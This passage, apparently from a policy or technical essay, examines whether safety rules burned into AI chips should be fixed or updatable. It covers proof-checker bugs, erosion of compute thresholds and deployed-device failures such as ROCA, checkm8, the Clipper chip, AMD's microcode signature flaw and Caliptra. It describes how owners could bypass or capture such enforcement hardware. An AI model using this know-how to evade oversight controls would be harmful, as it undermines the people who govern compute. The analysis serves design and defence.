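A device can also run two checkers and accept a proof only if both accept it. Chris Bailey wrote the checker nanoda independently of the official kernel and in a different programming language, and it shared only one of the five flaws. The checker lean4lean, described in *Lean4Lean*, is a poor choice for the second checker. According to Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, lean4lean's code derives directly from the official kernel, so it probably shares some of the same bugs, and it did share the nested-type flaw.

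One shared flaw in five would correspond to a β of 0.2 in the beta-factor model, though the sample is tiny. If each checker has a 10 per cent chance a year of a serious flaw, a fixed device with one checker has a 41 per cent chance of becoming vulnerable over five years. With two checkers and a β of 0.2, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and slightly more than half of that comes from unrelated flaws that are open at the same time.

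Kumar's false disproof shows that somebody can exploit such a pair of flaws. It passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda through a different bug in each. The kernel never inspected one expression, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it. People who had installed the latest nanoda were safe, and Lean's developers advised everyone checking possibly dishonest proofs to update both programs. Owners of a fixed device cannot update either checker, so every flaw in one remains, and an attacker can combine it with flaws found later.

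Independent programmers also make some of the same mistakes. On Lean Kernel Arena, nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one of 97 invalid test proofs, and six of those nine accept the same one. Some of the checkers seem to be variants of one program, which would explain part of the overlap. The official checker rejects all 97, but this is weak evidence that it has no other flaws, because developers can see the tests and repair their checkers to pass them.

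Each extra checker can also reject valid proofs. In the same test, lean4lean wrongly rejects seven of the 150 valid proofs. Some of those test cases are deliberately difficult, and a device might never receive a similar proof, but burning two checkers into the hardware makes every false rejection by either one permanent. The two checkers must also use the same definition of a valid proof, because any difference in how they interpret an unusual proof will block it, even if neither is wrong.

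*Lean4Lean* lists formal verification as a third way to reduce the risk, alongside testing and independent reimplementation. Verification is the most demanding of the three, but it suits a small checker that never changes, because the proof is needed only once. The checker could still fail if the specification used in the proof, or the chip, is wrong.

### Design errors in the chip

Chips have design errors too. Makers of large processors publish lists, which can be long, of errors found after sale, known as errata. These lists are a poor guide to how many errors a small security circuit would have. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, while each of Petrie's proposed security blocks has fewer than 40,000. Engineers can examine a circuit that small far more thoroughly, and perhaps prove that it matches its specification.

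The number of published errata would also be misleading because many have little effect on owners. Makers can often work around an error by changing firmware or microcode, a rewritable layer of instructions inside some processors. A fully fixed device can't be changed this way, so an error that would be a minor nuisance in an ordinary processor might be permanent.

Another common measure is the proportion of chip designs that work properly when first manufactured. Companies often need a second version. Customers never receive the faulty chips, so errors found at this stage do no harm after sale, but they show that simulation and review miss errors that appear when a real chip runs. A designer who plans to build a checker permanently into a chip should therefore expect to pay for at least one trial version and a long period of testing before selling any.

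Copying a circuit doesn't protect against its design errors. Putting thousands of Petrie's blocks on one chip makes it hard for an owner to disable them all by tampering, but if the block wrongly accepts a certain malformed licence, every copy will accept it. Aarne and Petrie's pair of guarantee processors would protect better against such errors if the rival blocs design their processors separately and don't buy the same component from the same supplier.

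### Rules that were right and became wrong

A rule may need changing even if nobody made a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. If training efficiency triples every year, then after three years 10^26 operations will be enough to train a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 at the start. The future rate is uncertain, and even modest differences in it compound quickly.

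| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^26 operations are worth after three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| Fivefold | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the fixed limit is eight times too loose after three years. The designer could instead burn in a schedule that cuts the limit to a third of its value each year, bringing it to about 4 × 10^23 after five years. If efficiency had only doubled each year, that limit would be almost eight times stricter than intended, and if efficiency had grown fivefold a year, it would be about thirteen times too loose. A schedule is still better than a constant in all three cases, but it needs a tamper-proof clock, and it will catch more ordinary work as the limit falls.

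Partial updating has the same problem. In the earlier example, a chip's signers can move the limit between 10^25 and 10^27. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset only about two years of threefold annual gains. To lower it further, the signers would need the larger majority required for new firmware.

A permanent baseline permits more capable models every year. If training efficiency triples annually, a baseline of 10^23 operations would, after a little over six years, permit models as capable as those the original 10^26 limit was meant to catch. Some of the first chips could still be running by then. To protect small-scale users without eventually undoing the rule, a designer has to set the baseline much lower than seems necessary at the start, or limit something other than operations, such as the number of connected chips.

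A threshold loses some of its meaning each year, whereas a signature scheme works until somebody breaks it and then gives no protection. Most signatures in use today rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or solving a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve both quickly. Anyone with such a computer could work out a signer's private key from the public key, which is stored in every chip.

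If a device relies on signatures, fixed rules don't protect it from an attacker who can recover signing keys, because the attacker could forge certificates from any listed evaluator. On an updatable chip, the attacker could also sign new firmware. Requiring more signatures would hardly help if all the signers use the same scheme, since the method that recovers one key recovers the rest. In the beta-factor model, β would be close to 1.

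Designers can avoid much of this risk by choosing a different scheme before manufacture. Hash-based signatures depend only on the security of the short fingerprints that chips already compute, and no known quantum method breaks them efficiently. NIST, the US standards agency, published a standard for one such scheme in August 2024. Its smallest signatures are nearly 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common older scheme, but even five of them total only about 40 kilobytes. A cautious designer could require each signer to use both an old and a new scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. The boot ROM has to support the new scheme from the start, because an update adding it later would be signed with the old scheme, whose signatures an attacker might be able to forge by then.

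## Deployed devices whose fixed parts failed

In autumn 2017, a security flaw forced Estonia to change the signature scheme on about 800,000 identity cards already in use. The change was possible because the chips had supported a second scheme from the start and the state could update the cards remotely. The same flaw affected security tokens whose firmware can't be changed, which allows a rough comparison between fixed and updatable devices.

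### One flaw in three kinds of device

The flaw, known as ROCA, was in a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated keys for RSA, a common scheme for signatures and encryption, but used a shortcut that made the keys weak. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that anyone with a public key from this library could calculate the private key. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that this takes about 140 years of processor time for a common key length, or roughly $1,000 in electricity. CRoCS's *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, the researchers' announcement, traces the flaw to chips made as early as 2012. In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Estonian Information System Authority put the number of affected chips worldwide at 1 billion or more.

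Yubico, one of Infineon's customers, makes YubiKeys, small tokens that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2017-01* (2017), Infineon told the company about the flaw on 12 May 2017, and by 6 June every YubiKey 4 it shipped had different key-generation code. Tokens already sold kept the old code, and a disclosure agreement kept the flaw secret until 16 October. Owners of those tokens could then apply for a replacement, or generate an RSA key on a computer and load it onto the token. They could also use the token to generate keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, a different family of schemes that the flaw did not affect. Yubico estimated in *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* that about 2 per cent of its customers used the affected function.

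Estonians use their identity cards to log in to online services and sign documents with legal force. The Masaryk researchers notified the state on 30 August 2017. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), an update was ready on 25 October, and on 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a person, and services reject suspended certificates. Owners could renew their certificates by updating their cards at home or at a police service point.

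The Authority reported in *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) that 494,000 cards, or 95 per cent of those in electronic use, had been renewed by the end of March 2018. The state then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

The library was also in trusted platform modules, security chips that store keys inside computers. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates by the time the researchers published the flaw. The Register's *Never mind the WPA2 drama* (2017) told owners to replace their weak keys after updating, because new firmware does not strengthen keys the old firmware made. Thomas Ptáček, a cryptography specialist quoted there, expected people to be checking for such keys for the next ten years.

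| | YubiKey 4 | Estonian identity cards | Computer security chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware after sale | Fixed | Updatable | Updatable |
| Number affected | Total unknown; about 2% of customers used the function | About 800,000 | Chips in millions of computers |
| Remedy | A different kind of key, or a new token | An update that moved cards to elliptic curves | An update, then new keys |
| Time | 25 days to correct new tokens; 157 days until owners heard of the workarounds | 56 days from the researchers' notice to the update | Several makers had updates ready at publication |
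| Cost | Unknown | At least €4 million, plus working hours | Unknown |
| Remaining exposure | Old tokens still generate weak RSA keys | Cards that nobody renewed lost their electronic functions | Old keys stay weak until owners replace them |

A YubiKey owner could have a safe key on 16 October, nine days before Estonia's update was ready, even though nobody could change the token's code. The code already supported an unaffected scheme, so the owner could replace the key with one that used it. The equivalent on an AI chip would be a fixed checker with updatable parameters.

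Estonia could not use either workaround so easily. Its rules required each card to generate its own keys, for good reason. Parsovs (2020) found in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* that the manufacturer had sometimes broken this rule and put the same private key on different people's cards, which allowed them to impersonate each other. Moving to elliptic curves required new software on the cards and on users' computers, and changes to many online services. The update stopped the cards from using Infineon's library but did not repair the library itself.

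Estonia's power to suspend certificates did as much for security as the update. By 8 December, a hundred days after the researchers' notice, owners had renewed only 327,000 cards, but the suspension had protected everyone since 3 November. Yubico had no similar way to stop services from accepting weak keys. On an AI chip, an expired licence could serve the same purpose as a suspended certificate.

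### Countries that could not update their cards

Identity cards in other countries are a fairer comparison with Estonia's cards than YubiKeys are, because they did the same job. The Estonian Information System Authority says Estonia is the only country with a system for remote renewal, and reports that other countries revoked the affected certificates. Spain's police confirmed in IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* that they had deactivated the certificates on cards made since April 2015. A Spanish newspaper estimated that this could affect more than 17 million cards.

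Mass revocation would have been far more disruptive in Estonia, where people relied on the cards much more. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), which draws on interviews with 41 experts who had worked on the case, lists health systems, tax services, financial transactions and the government's document exchange among the services that revocation would have disrupted. Cybernetica estimated that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year, because the state would first have had to choose a new chip, program it and have it certified.

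Estonia had also updated cards remotely twice before, according to course notes from the University of Tartu. The first round replaced wrongly formatted certificates, and the second replaced certificates that relied on an outdated fingerprint method. The system still struggled when hundreds of thousands of people used it at once. About 18,000 cards predated the system and could not be updated remotely, so their owners had to visit a service point, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*.

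Estonia had an update system but did not act quickly. Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* reports, based on letters the newspaper obtained, that Estonian officials heard of the flaw on 15 June and learned four days later that Austria had already shut down similar cards. If that is right, the update came 132 days after the first warning, and officials did nothing about the flaw for 76 of those days. The newspaper speculates that they wanted to protect the country's reputation just before its presidency of the EU Council. Estonia kept issuing cards with the flaw for eight weeks after the researchers' notice.

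Postimees puts the cost at €4 million or more in direct expenses and at least as much again in working hours, which together come to about €16 per renewed card. This figure is rough because the same article also puts half the direct expenses at around €1.5 million, which would make direct expenses closer to €3 million.

Estonia has since chosen cards that accept remote updates, so that future threats will not force people to replace them, officials say in Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia*. These claims come from the state and the manufacturer, and the cards have not yet been through a similar emergency.

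### Yubico's refusal to allow updates

Yubico, by contrast, kept its firmware fixed. The company, quoted in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, says it lets nobody read or alter a YubiKey's firmware, to prevent attacks that might compromise the token. Nobody can therefore use an update to weaken tokens already in use, but the benefit of this protection is hard to judge because an attack that nobody could attempt leaves no evidence. Other manufacturers, including Nitrokey, allow updates.

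In March 2019 Yubico found a flaw in a series of tokens certified for US government use. Because the tokens' firmware could not be updated, the company had to replace them. *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) gives 30 April as the date when corrected tokens became available. When Yubico published the advisory, it estimated that it had replaced most of the affected tokens or was in the process of doing so. The new firmware also had to be certified again, which would have delayed a fix for updatable tokens too.

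A larger group of tokens turned out to be faulty in 2024. Thomas Roche, a researcher at the security company NinjaLab, found that Infineon's library leaked information while it made elliptic-curve signatures. The flaw, called EUCLEAK, let an attacker recover a token's private key and clone the token. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated it moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, because the attacker would need the token itself, special equipment and knowledge of the target's accounts. IT Brew's *Yubikey vulnerability allows attackers to clone device* (2024) lists the YubiKey 5 series with firmware older than 5.7 among the affected products, along with several other lines. According to SC Media, Yubico claimed to have sold more than 22 million YubiKeys, but that total includes tokens without the flaw.

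Owners of old tokens could set a PIN, shorten login sessions so that they would notice a missing token sooner, or use RSA keys for some functions. Grimm's *Older Yubikeys compromised by unpatchable 2FA bug* pointed anyone who wanted a replacement to newer YubiKeys or other manufacturers. Yubico had switched new tokens to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, a few months before the flaw became public.

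In 2017 the safe choice was to move from RSA to elliptic curves, and in 2024 it was the reverse. Nobody could have known in advance which scheme to keep in reserve. A reserve scheme also helps only where the device can use it. FIDO, the login standard that many people buy a YubiKey for, relies by default on the elliptic-curve signatures affected in 2024, so switching to RSA did not help there.

### Boot code in consoles and phones

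A boot ROM flaw is more serious than a flaw in one cryptographic function, because the boot ROM checks everything that runs after it. In April 2018 Kate Temkin, of the hacking group ReSwitched, disclosed such a flaw in the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. It let anyone holding the console run software that Nintendo had not approved. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) cites ReSwitched's count of 14.8 million consoles already shipped. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the flaw was in Tegra chips older than the X2, so it affected other products too.

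Nvidia had provided a way to correct the boot ROM, but only in the factory. The chip contains fuses that can hold small pieces of code, which correct faults in the boot ROM each time the chip starts. The factory then burns another fuse that prevents further corrections. According to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*, later consoles were sold with patch fuses that fixed the flaw. Consoles already sold remained permanently vulnerable. Nintendo could still detect altered consoles when they connected to its servers and ban them, as HotHardware suggested, but this would not stop people from using them offline.

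Patch fuses let a maker correct a bug found late in production without redesigning the chip. For AI chips, that could save much of the 1 to 4 years that Petrie and Aarne allow for a hardware change, though it would not fix chips already in data centres. A designer could leave a few patch fuses open after sale and require a signature before the chip burns one. That would give the owner a limited number of repairs, but someone would then have the authority to update the boot ROM.

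In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, a program that exploits a flaw in the boot ROM of Apple's phone chips. It worked on every generation from the A5 to the A11, used in the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that hundreds of millions of devices were affected. The A12 and later chips did not have the flaw. Apple could not fix the older chips with software, so the only complete remedy was a newer phone.

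An attacker could not use the flaw over the internet. Malwarebytes corrected *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) to explain that "permanent" meant only that Apple could not patch the flaw. The exploit did not rewrite the boot ROM. The flaw therefore posed little risk to owners who kept hold of their phones, and it gave anyone who wanted to escape Apple's restrictions a lasting way to do so.

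Apple sold seven generations of chips with the flaw from 2011 to 2017. Designers have good reasons to reuse boot code that seems to work, but any fault in it then affects every product that contains it. If AI chips reused a burned-in checker across generations in the same way, a flaw discovered in the newest chips could also let people bypass the checker on most of the older ones still running.

### The Clipper chip

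The US government tried to put an enforcement rule into hardware with the Clipper chip. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced a voluntary programme for encrypting telephone calls with this tamper-resistant chip (ACM, 1994). The chip used strong encryption, but it also sent a copy of each conversation's key in a form that only the government could read, so that investigators with a wiretap could listen in. Blaze, in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, later described the system as highly controversial.

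The rule therefore depended on the chip's ability to tell whether the accompanying copy of the key was genuine. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), by Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed that the check was too weak to stop people from using the encryption without giving the government a usable copy. AT&T replied that Blaze had worked on a related card for stored messages and that live telephone calls were different.

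The weakness was in the chip's design, so nobody had to open or alter the chip to exploit it. The check was a 16-bit checksum, according to *Re: Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a message to the Cypherpunks mailing list. Such a checksum has 65,536 possible values, far too few to keep out someone with a computer and some time. The checksum, the chip's serial number and the conversation's key completely filled a 128-bit block, so the designers could not have lengthened the checksum without changing the format, which would have required new chips.

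The government had kept important parts of the design secret, so Blaze had to work out by experiment what the check did. The secrecy prevented independent review of the check before manufacture, but Blaze still found the weakness using a sample device. A burned-in checker needs public review more than one its maker can replace later.

### How far these cases apply to AI chips

These cases cannot show how often boot ROMs or cryptographic libraries fail, because fixed parts that work don't make the news. When checkm8 was released in 2019, MacRumors noted that nobody had publicly released a similar boot ROM exploit for an iPhone since 2010. But Apple had been selling phones with the flaw that checkm8 exploits for most of those nine years, so a long period without reports is weak evidence that a fixed part is sound.

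Several of the flaws required physical access, which is little obstacle when the attacker owns the device. A YubiKey protects against thieves, who must first get hold of it, but a Switch or an AI chip restricts its owner, who already has it. Yubico could reasonably call EUCLEAK moderate, but a similar leak in an AI chip could be severe if the chip's owner could use the stolen key to forge usage reports. The owner would have years to work on the chip and could afford the equipment. A tamper-evident enclosure like the one Petrie and Aarne propose would make the attack harder, although Blaze's method needed no tampering.

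The devices described here are also much easier to replace than AI chips. Yubico can post a customer a new token, and the customer can use a spare while waiting. A company with a hundred thousand AI chips would lose their computing power during the replacement. Nintendo can ban altered consoles from its servers, but a similar ban would not stop faulty AI chips, because they do not need the maker's servers to work. Other chips in the same cluster could stop exchanging data with a faulty chip, but only if the designer had built in a way to recognise one.

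Despite these differences, all of these makers could correct new products much sooner than old ones. An alternative method already on the device helped both Estonia and the YubiKey owners, and including one costs far less than replacing hardware.

However, an AI chip would need a different way to switch between methods. YubiKey owners could choose their own scheme because they wanted the safe one, but an AI chip's owner might choose the faulty one. The designer would have to give the choice to somebody else, who would then have a small update authority. The chip could avoid this by always requiring both methods to approve, but then, as with two burned-in checkers, any false rejection by either would be permanent.

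## Deployed devices whose rules can be changed

Yubico's customers could not repair their tokens, but they knew nobody would change the firmware after sale. In May 2023, owners of the Ledger hardware wallet, another small security device, discovered that they had no such assurance.

### Ledger Recover

A hardware wallet stores the private keys that control its owner's cryptocurrency and signs payments without releasing them. In November 2022 Ledger, a French wallet maker, told a worried customer that the keys never left the wallet's secure chip and that a firmware update could not extract them, according to Rekt's *Recover*. Six months later Ledger announced Recover, an optional subscription that came with a firmware update. The subscriber's wallet would back up the recovery phrase, a list of words that can recreate the keys. It would split the backup and send the parts to separate companies.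 Subscribers who lost their wallets could get the phrase back by passing an identity check.

If an owner did not subscribe to Recover, the wallet sent nothing. But owners now knew that an update could add a function for exporting what the secure chip protected. Ledger's support team conceded this in a tweet that Digital Money Box's *CoinDesk* quotes: "it is and always has been possible to write firmware that facilitates key extraction". The team added that customers had always trusted Ledger not to release such firmware. Recover therefore gave Ledger no new power, since whoever could sign the firmware could already add such a function.

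Ledger denied that this amounted to a back door. In Blockworks' *‘There Is No Backdoor,’ Ledger Says in Response to Recover Reactions*, chief executive Pascal Gauthier argued that a back door would mean controlling every wallet, for instance through automated updates, whereas only the owner could enter the PIN and press the buttons. This does limit Ledger, which could not alter a wallet that its owner was not using. But few owners can judge what an update does before they approve it.

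In *Ledger Recover*, Gauthier (2023) apologised for how the company had announced the service, but not for the service itself. He promised to publish as much of the operating system's code as possible and to delay Recover until that was done. BeInCrypto reported that by late July the company's public plan listed tools that let customers set up their own backup provider.

Outsiders can search published code for a hidden export function, but this protects an owner only if somebody can confirm that the wallet runs that code. Ledger alone still signs the next version, and a court could order it to use its signing key. Gauthier said that subpoenas for the backups, a related worry, would not be an issue for most customers.

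An AI chip's guarantee processor could expose its owner in the same way. If the processor can read a developer's model to check a training run, a signed update could make it send the model to someone else, unless a fixed circuit limits what it can transmit.

### AMD's faulty signature check

An update authority can also lose control of a device without losing its keys. AMD's processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but researchers at Google found that they also accepted microcode from other people. The researchers traced the flaw to AMD's use of a function called CMAC in the signature check (quoted in Openwall, 2025). CMAC does not provide all the guarantees that a signature needs from its hash function.

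Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists five generations of processor as affected, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. An attacker needed administrator rights on the machine, which a data centre's operator already has. AMD sells a feature that encrypts a cloud customer's virtual machine to protect it from the operator. According to AMD's advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*, malicious microcode could let an attacker read and alter such a machine. The flaw therefore gave AMD's update authority to the operator, whom the feature was meant to keep out.

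Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix about two and a half months later, according to 3DTested's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that Tavis Ormandy, one of the finders, noticed in January 2025 that an Asus web page already mentioned a patch for an undisclosed AMD signature flaw. AMD and Google published their joint disclosure the next month.

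The faulty check was in the processor's read-only memory, so AMD could not rewrite it. Each computer maker has to distribute the full repair in a new BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. The BIOS runs before the operating system and can install corrected microcode before anyone can load a malicious version. Nintendo had no such early layer to use when it faced a boot ROM flaw.

But the repair works only if the machine's operator installs the new BIOS. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* describes a companion update that lets a machine prove its firmware is current, so a cloud customer can refuse to use a machine that lacks the repair. A regulator could demand the same proof from the owner of an AI chip. The loss model left out cases like this one, in which a flaw leads directly to capture.

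### Updates that need the owner's passcode

Google designed its Pixel phones not to rely on a valid signature alone, because it accepts that someone might misuse its signing keys. Willden (*Insider Attack Resistance*, 2018) points out that the keys must exist somewhere and that some employees must have access to them, which exposes those employees to coercion and deception.

A Pixel encrypts its owner's data, and a separate security chip guards the secrets needed to decrypt it. The chip checks the passcode and limits how quickly anyone can guess. Without further protection, somebody with a stolen phone and Google's signing key could install firmware that skips both steps. Mayrhofer (2019), in *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem*, outlines how the Pixel 3 prevents this:

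1. The security chip has two slots for firmware and runs the version in the active one.
2. When a signed update arrives, the chip stores it in the inactive slot and puts it on "hold", which means that the chip does not yet trust it.
3. The owner enters the passcode.
4. If the passcode is correct, the chip makes the new version active. Otherwise it keeps running the old one.
5. Somebody who doesn't know the passcode can still reset it, for instance to refurbish a returned phone, but the chip first erases its secrets. The owner's data then stays unreadable forever.

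The Pixel 2 did this more awkwardly. Its chip erased the secrets whenever anyone updated the program that checked the passcode, so Google had to install a new program beside the old one and move the secrets across when the owner next used them.

This arrangement protects a locked phone from a thief who has stolen the signing key, and from a government that has ordered Google to sign weaker firmware. XDA Developers' *Google Details the Tamper-Resistant Hardware Security Module on the Pixel 2* reports Google's claim that nobody, including Google, can weaken the passcode check without knowing the passcode.

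The rule does not protect an owner who is still using the phone. A malicious update can wait until the owner, who has no reason to suspect anything, unlocks the phone as usual. The rule also covers only the security chip, so a malicious operating system could still copy data while the phone is unlocked. If an update repairs a flaw, the flaw remains until the owner enters the passcode.

Mayrhofer addresses malicious system software by making it visible. A Pixel can send out a signed fingerprint of the data that describes its system software, and anyone can compare this with the fingerprint of the version Google has published. A mismatch would show that the phone had received different software from everyone else's. Somebody still has to examine the published version, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the phone runs it.

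On an AI chip, the passcode rule would let the owner veto every update, so it would not work if the safety rules are meant to restrain the owner. The forced reset is more useful because an authority could install a new rule without the owner's consent, but the chip would first erase the keys to any models and data stored on it. The authority could then interrupt the owner's work but not read it, which is the division of power that Dalrymple wants. An honest owner would lose anything not backed up, so the authority would need to give notice before forcing an update.

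### Two signatures in Caliptra

Caliptra, the open-source security block that Aarne and Petrie suggest building on, is intended for data-centre chips, including the graphics processors used for AI. It requires signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner, such as a cloud company. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification, sets out twelve checks that the boot ROM makes on new firmware. They amount to the following:

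1. The boot ROM computes a hash of the vendor's list of public keys and compares it with a hash that the factory burned into fuses.
2. It confirms that the vendor's current key is on the list and that nobody has revoked it.
3. It compares the owner's public keys with a hash in another set of fuses, if the owner has burned one there.
4. It verifies the vendor's signature and the owner's signature.
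5. It checks that the code matches the fingerprints in the signed package.
6. It compares the firmware's security version number with a minimum stored in fuses, and refuses anything lower.

Changing the firmware on a cloud company's chips requires signatures from both the vendor and the company, so neither a thief with the vendor's key nor a dishonest employee of the company can do it alone. This is k-of-n approval with k and n both equal to two, which means either party can also block a repair. If a bug makes the chip undercount operations, for example, the company can decline to sign the correction unless an expiring licence forces it to.

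The condition in step 3 leaves a gap when the owner's fuses are blank, because the chip then accepts whatever owner key arrives with the firmware at power-on and requires that key only until the power goes off. Someone who takes the machine can substitute a new owner key, although the firmware still needs the vendor's signature. The chip includes the owner key in the reports it sends to others, so a customer can notice the substitution.

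The vendor and the owner can install anything they both sign. That is reasonable in an ordinary data centre, but an AI safety rule also protects people outside it. A chip maker and its biggest customer might both profit from firmware that undercounts operations. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the boot ROM also require a signature from a third party or group.

Caliptra makes such a change harder to hide. It keeps a cumulative record of the firmware that has run since power-on, which new versions can add to but not erase. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a device that moves from a good version A to a bad version B and then to a good version C. An inspector who checked only the current version would miss B, but the record would show it. Switching the chip off clears the record, so an inspector would need reports often enough to notice a gap.

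### Counters made of fuses

Caliptra's rollback protection uses up fuses each time the minimum version number rises, so the minimum can rise only a limited number of times. *Caliptra* requires the counters for its own firmware to allow at least 64 increases. If the signers raised the minimum every month, 64 increases would last five years and four months, roughly the working life of an AI chip. With Dalrymple's ten-minute cycle, they would run out in less than eleven hours. Fuses can therefore protect occasional firmware releases, but a chip that often changes its parameters needs another way to reject old values.

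Other components may have far fewer steps. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* recommends storing each step in three fuses, so that one failed fuse does not lower the count, and its sample configuration gives each component eight steps. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip still rejects releases with lower numbers. But all later releases have to share the highest number, so an owner can reinstall any of them, including one with a known flaw. A thief with the signing keys could cause this by signing one release that raises the minimum to the limit.

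The specification saves steps by setting the minimum version separately from the running version. For example, version 10 can set the minimum at 7, so operators can return to versions 7 to 9 if version 10 is faulty. The signers raise the minimum, making older versions unusable, only when they are confident in the new one. A mistaken increase is permanent and still applies if the chip is resold.

Another fuse permanently turns off rollback protection. It exists for development and for operators who prevent rollback in some other way, and the specification forbids burning it on production devices. On an AI chip, anyone able to burn this fuse could let the owner go back to any version that verifies with the current keys. A designer who needs the fuse for testing should have the factory disable it before sale.

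Even a perfect counter does not guarantee that updates only make the rule stricter, because version 11 may permit more than version 10.

### A revocation list that grows

Personal computers have a closer equivalent of a tightening-only rule. Secure Boot, part of the UEFI standard for start-up firmware, checks the first software a computer loads against a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden programs and certificates. In normal use, the forbidden list only grows. Storage for this list is limited, so developers added a scheme called SBAT, which can reject every version of a boot program below a certain generation number without listing each one.

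On 13 August 2024, Microsoft released a Windows update that used SBAT to block old boot programs with known flaws. Microsoft had said the update would skip computers with both Windows and Linux installed. BornCity's *Microsoft responds to Linux boot bricked by Windows August 2024 update* reports that the update reached some of these computers anyway, and that even current versions of Linux would not start. The problem affected Windows 10 22H2 through the latest Windows 11, and Windows Server 2012 and newer, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft’s August Security Updates May Prevent Linux to Boot on Dual-Boot Devices*.

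This update would have passed a test for tightening, since it only removed programs from the set that a computer would run. The mistake was in deciding which computers should receive it. Nothing suggests that Microsoft intended to harm a competing system, but a captured authority could use the same power to do so deliberately.

Microsoft left the setting out of its updates from September 2024 onwards, according to a notice quoted in AskWoody's *dual boot resolution in preview updates*. That prevented new failures but did not undo the setting on computers that already had it. Microsoft promised a final fix in the same notice, and heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux* later reported that it had delivered one. In the meantime, owners could switch off Secure Boot and start Linux. An enforcement device would not give its owner such a switch, so a similar mistake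 would stop work until the signers corrected it, which a strict tightening-only rule would forbid.

### Replacing the keys on Windows computers

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011 and expired in 2026. Their expiry also tested how quickly a company can replace the keys in a huge number of devices.

| Certificate | What it authorises | Expiry in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | Changes to the trusted and forbidden lists | 24 June |
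| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | Boot programs from other companies, and firmware on add-on cards | 27 June |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | The Windows boot program | 19 October |

iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns* estimated that the change affected virtually every Windows device in the world. Microsoft knew the dates 15 years in advance and could reach most of the computers through its own update service. The work was still slow, because some start-up firmware could not accept the new certificates without an update from the computer's maker. Notebookcheck warned that on such machines Windows might attempt the replacement and fail to complete it.

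Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) describes a cautious rollout that had taken most of two years. The June update extended it to most of the supported consumer computers for which Microsoft had diagnostic data. The June expiry dates passed without widespread failures, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*. But Microsoft was still adding models to the automatic rollout on 8 September. Some hardware could not store the new certificates, and Microsoft had not published how many computers still lacked them.

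The last of the three certificates expired on 19 October. Fakti's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* reports that computers without the replacement certificates still start but no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot program or additions to the forbidden list. Without anyone choosing it, their start-up rules have in effect become fixed.

Computers kept working because an expired certificate does not stop them from starting, as Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) confirms. Aarne and Petrie's chips would instead lock when their rules expired. This would put far more pressure on owners to update, but any chip that could not accept new keys in time would stop working. The signers of an AI chip's rules would therefore have to test key replacement on every model well before the deadline, and probably keep the old and new keys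 valid at the same time for a year or more.

Replacing keys can also narrow what each one authorises. Microsoft split the second certificate in the table into two, so that a computer can trust the firmware on an add-on card without also trusting other companies' boot programs.

Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) reports that the certificates computers use to verify Microsoft's update servers expire in May and June 2027. A computer without replacements will lose access to Windows Update, though the owner of a supported system can restore it by manually installing the required update. An AI chip needs a similar second way to get new keys, because a chip that misses the update containing them cannot verify any later update signed with them.

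### Laws that require updates

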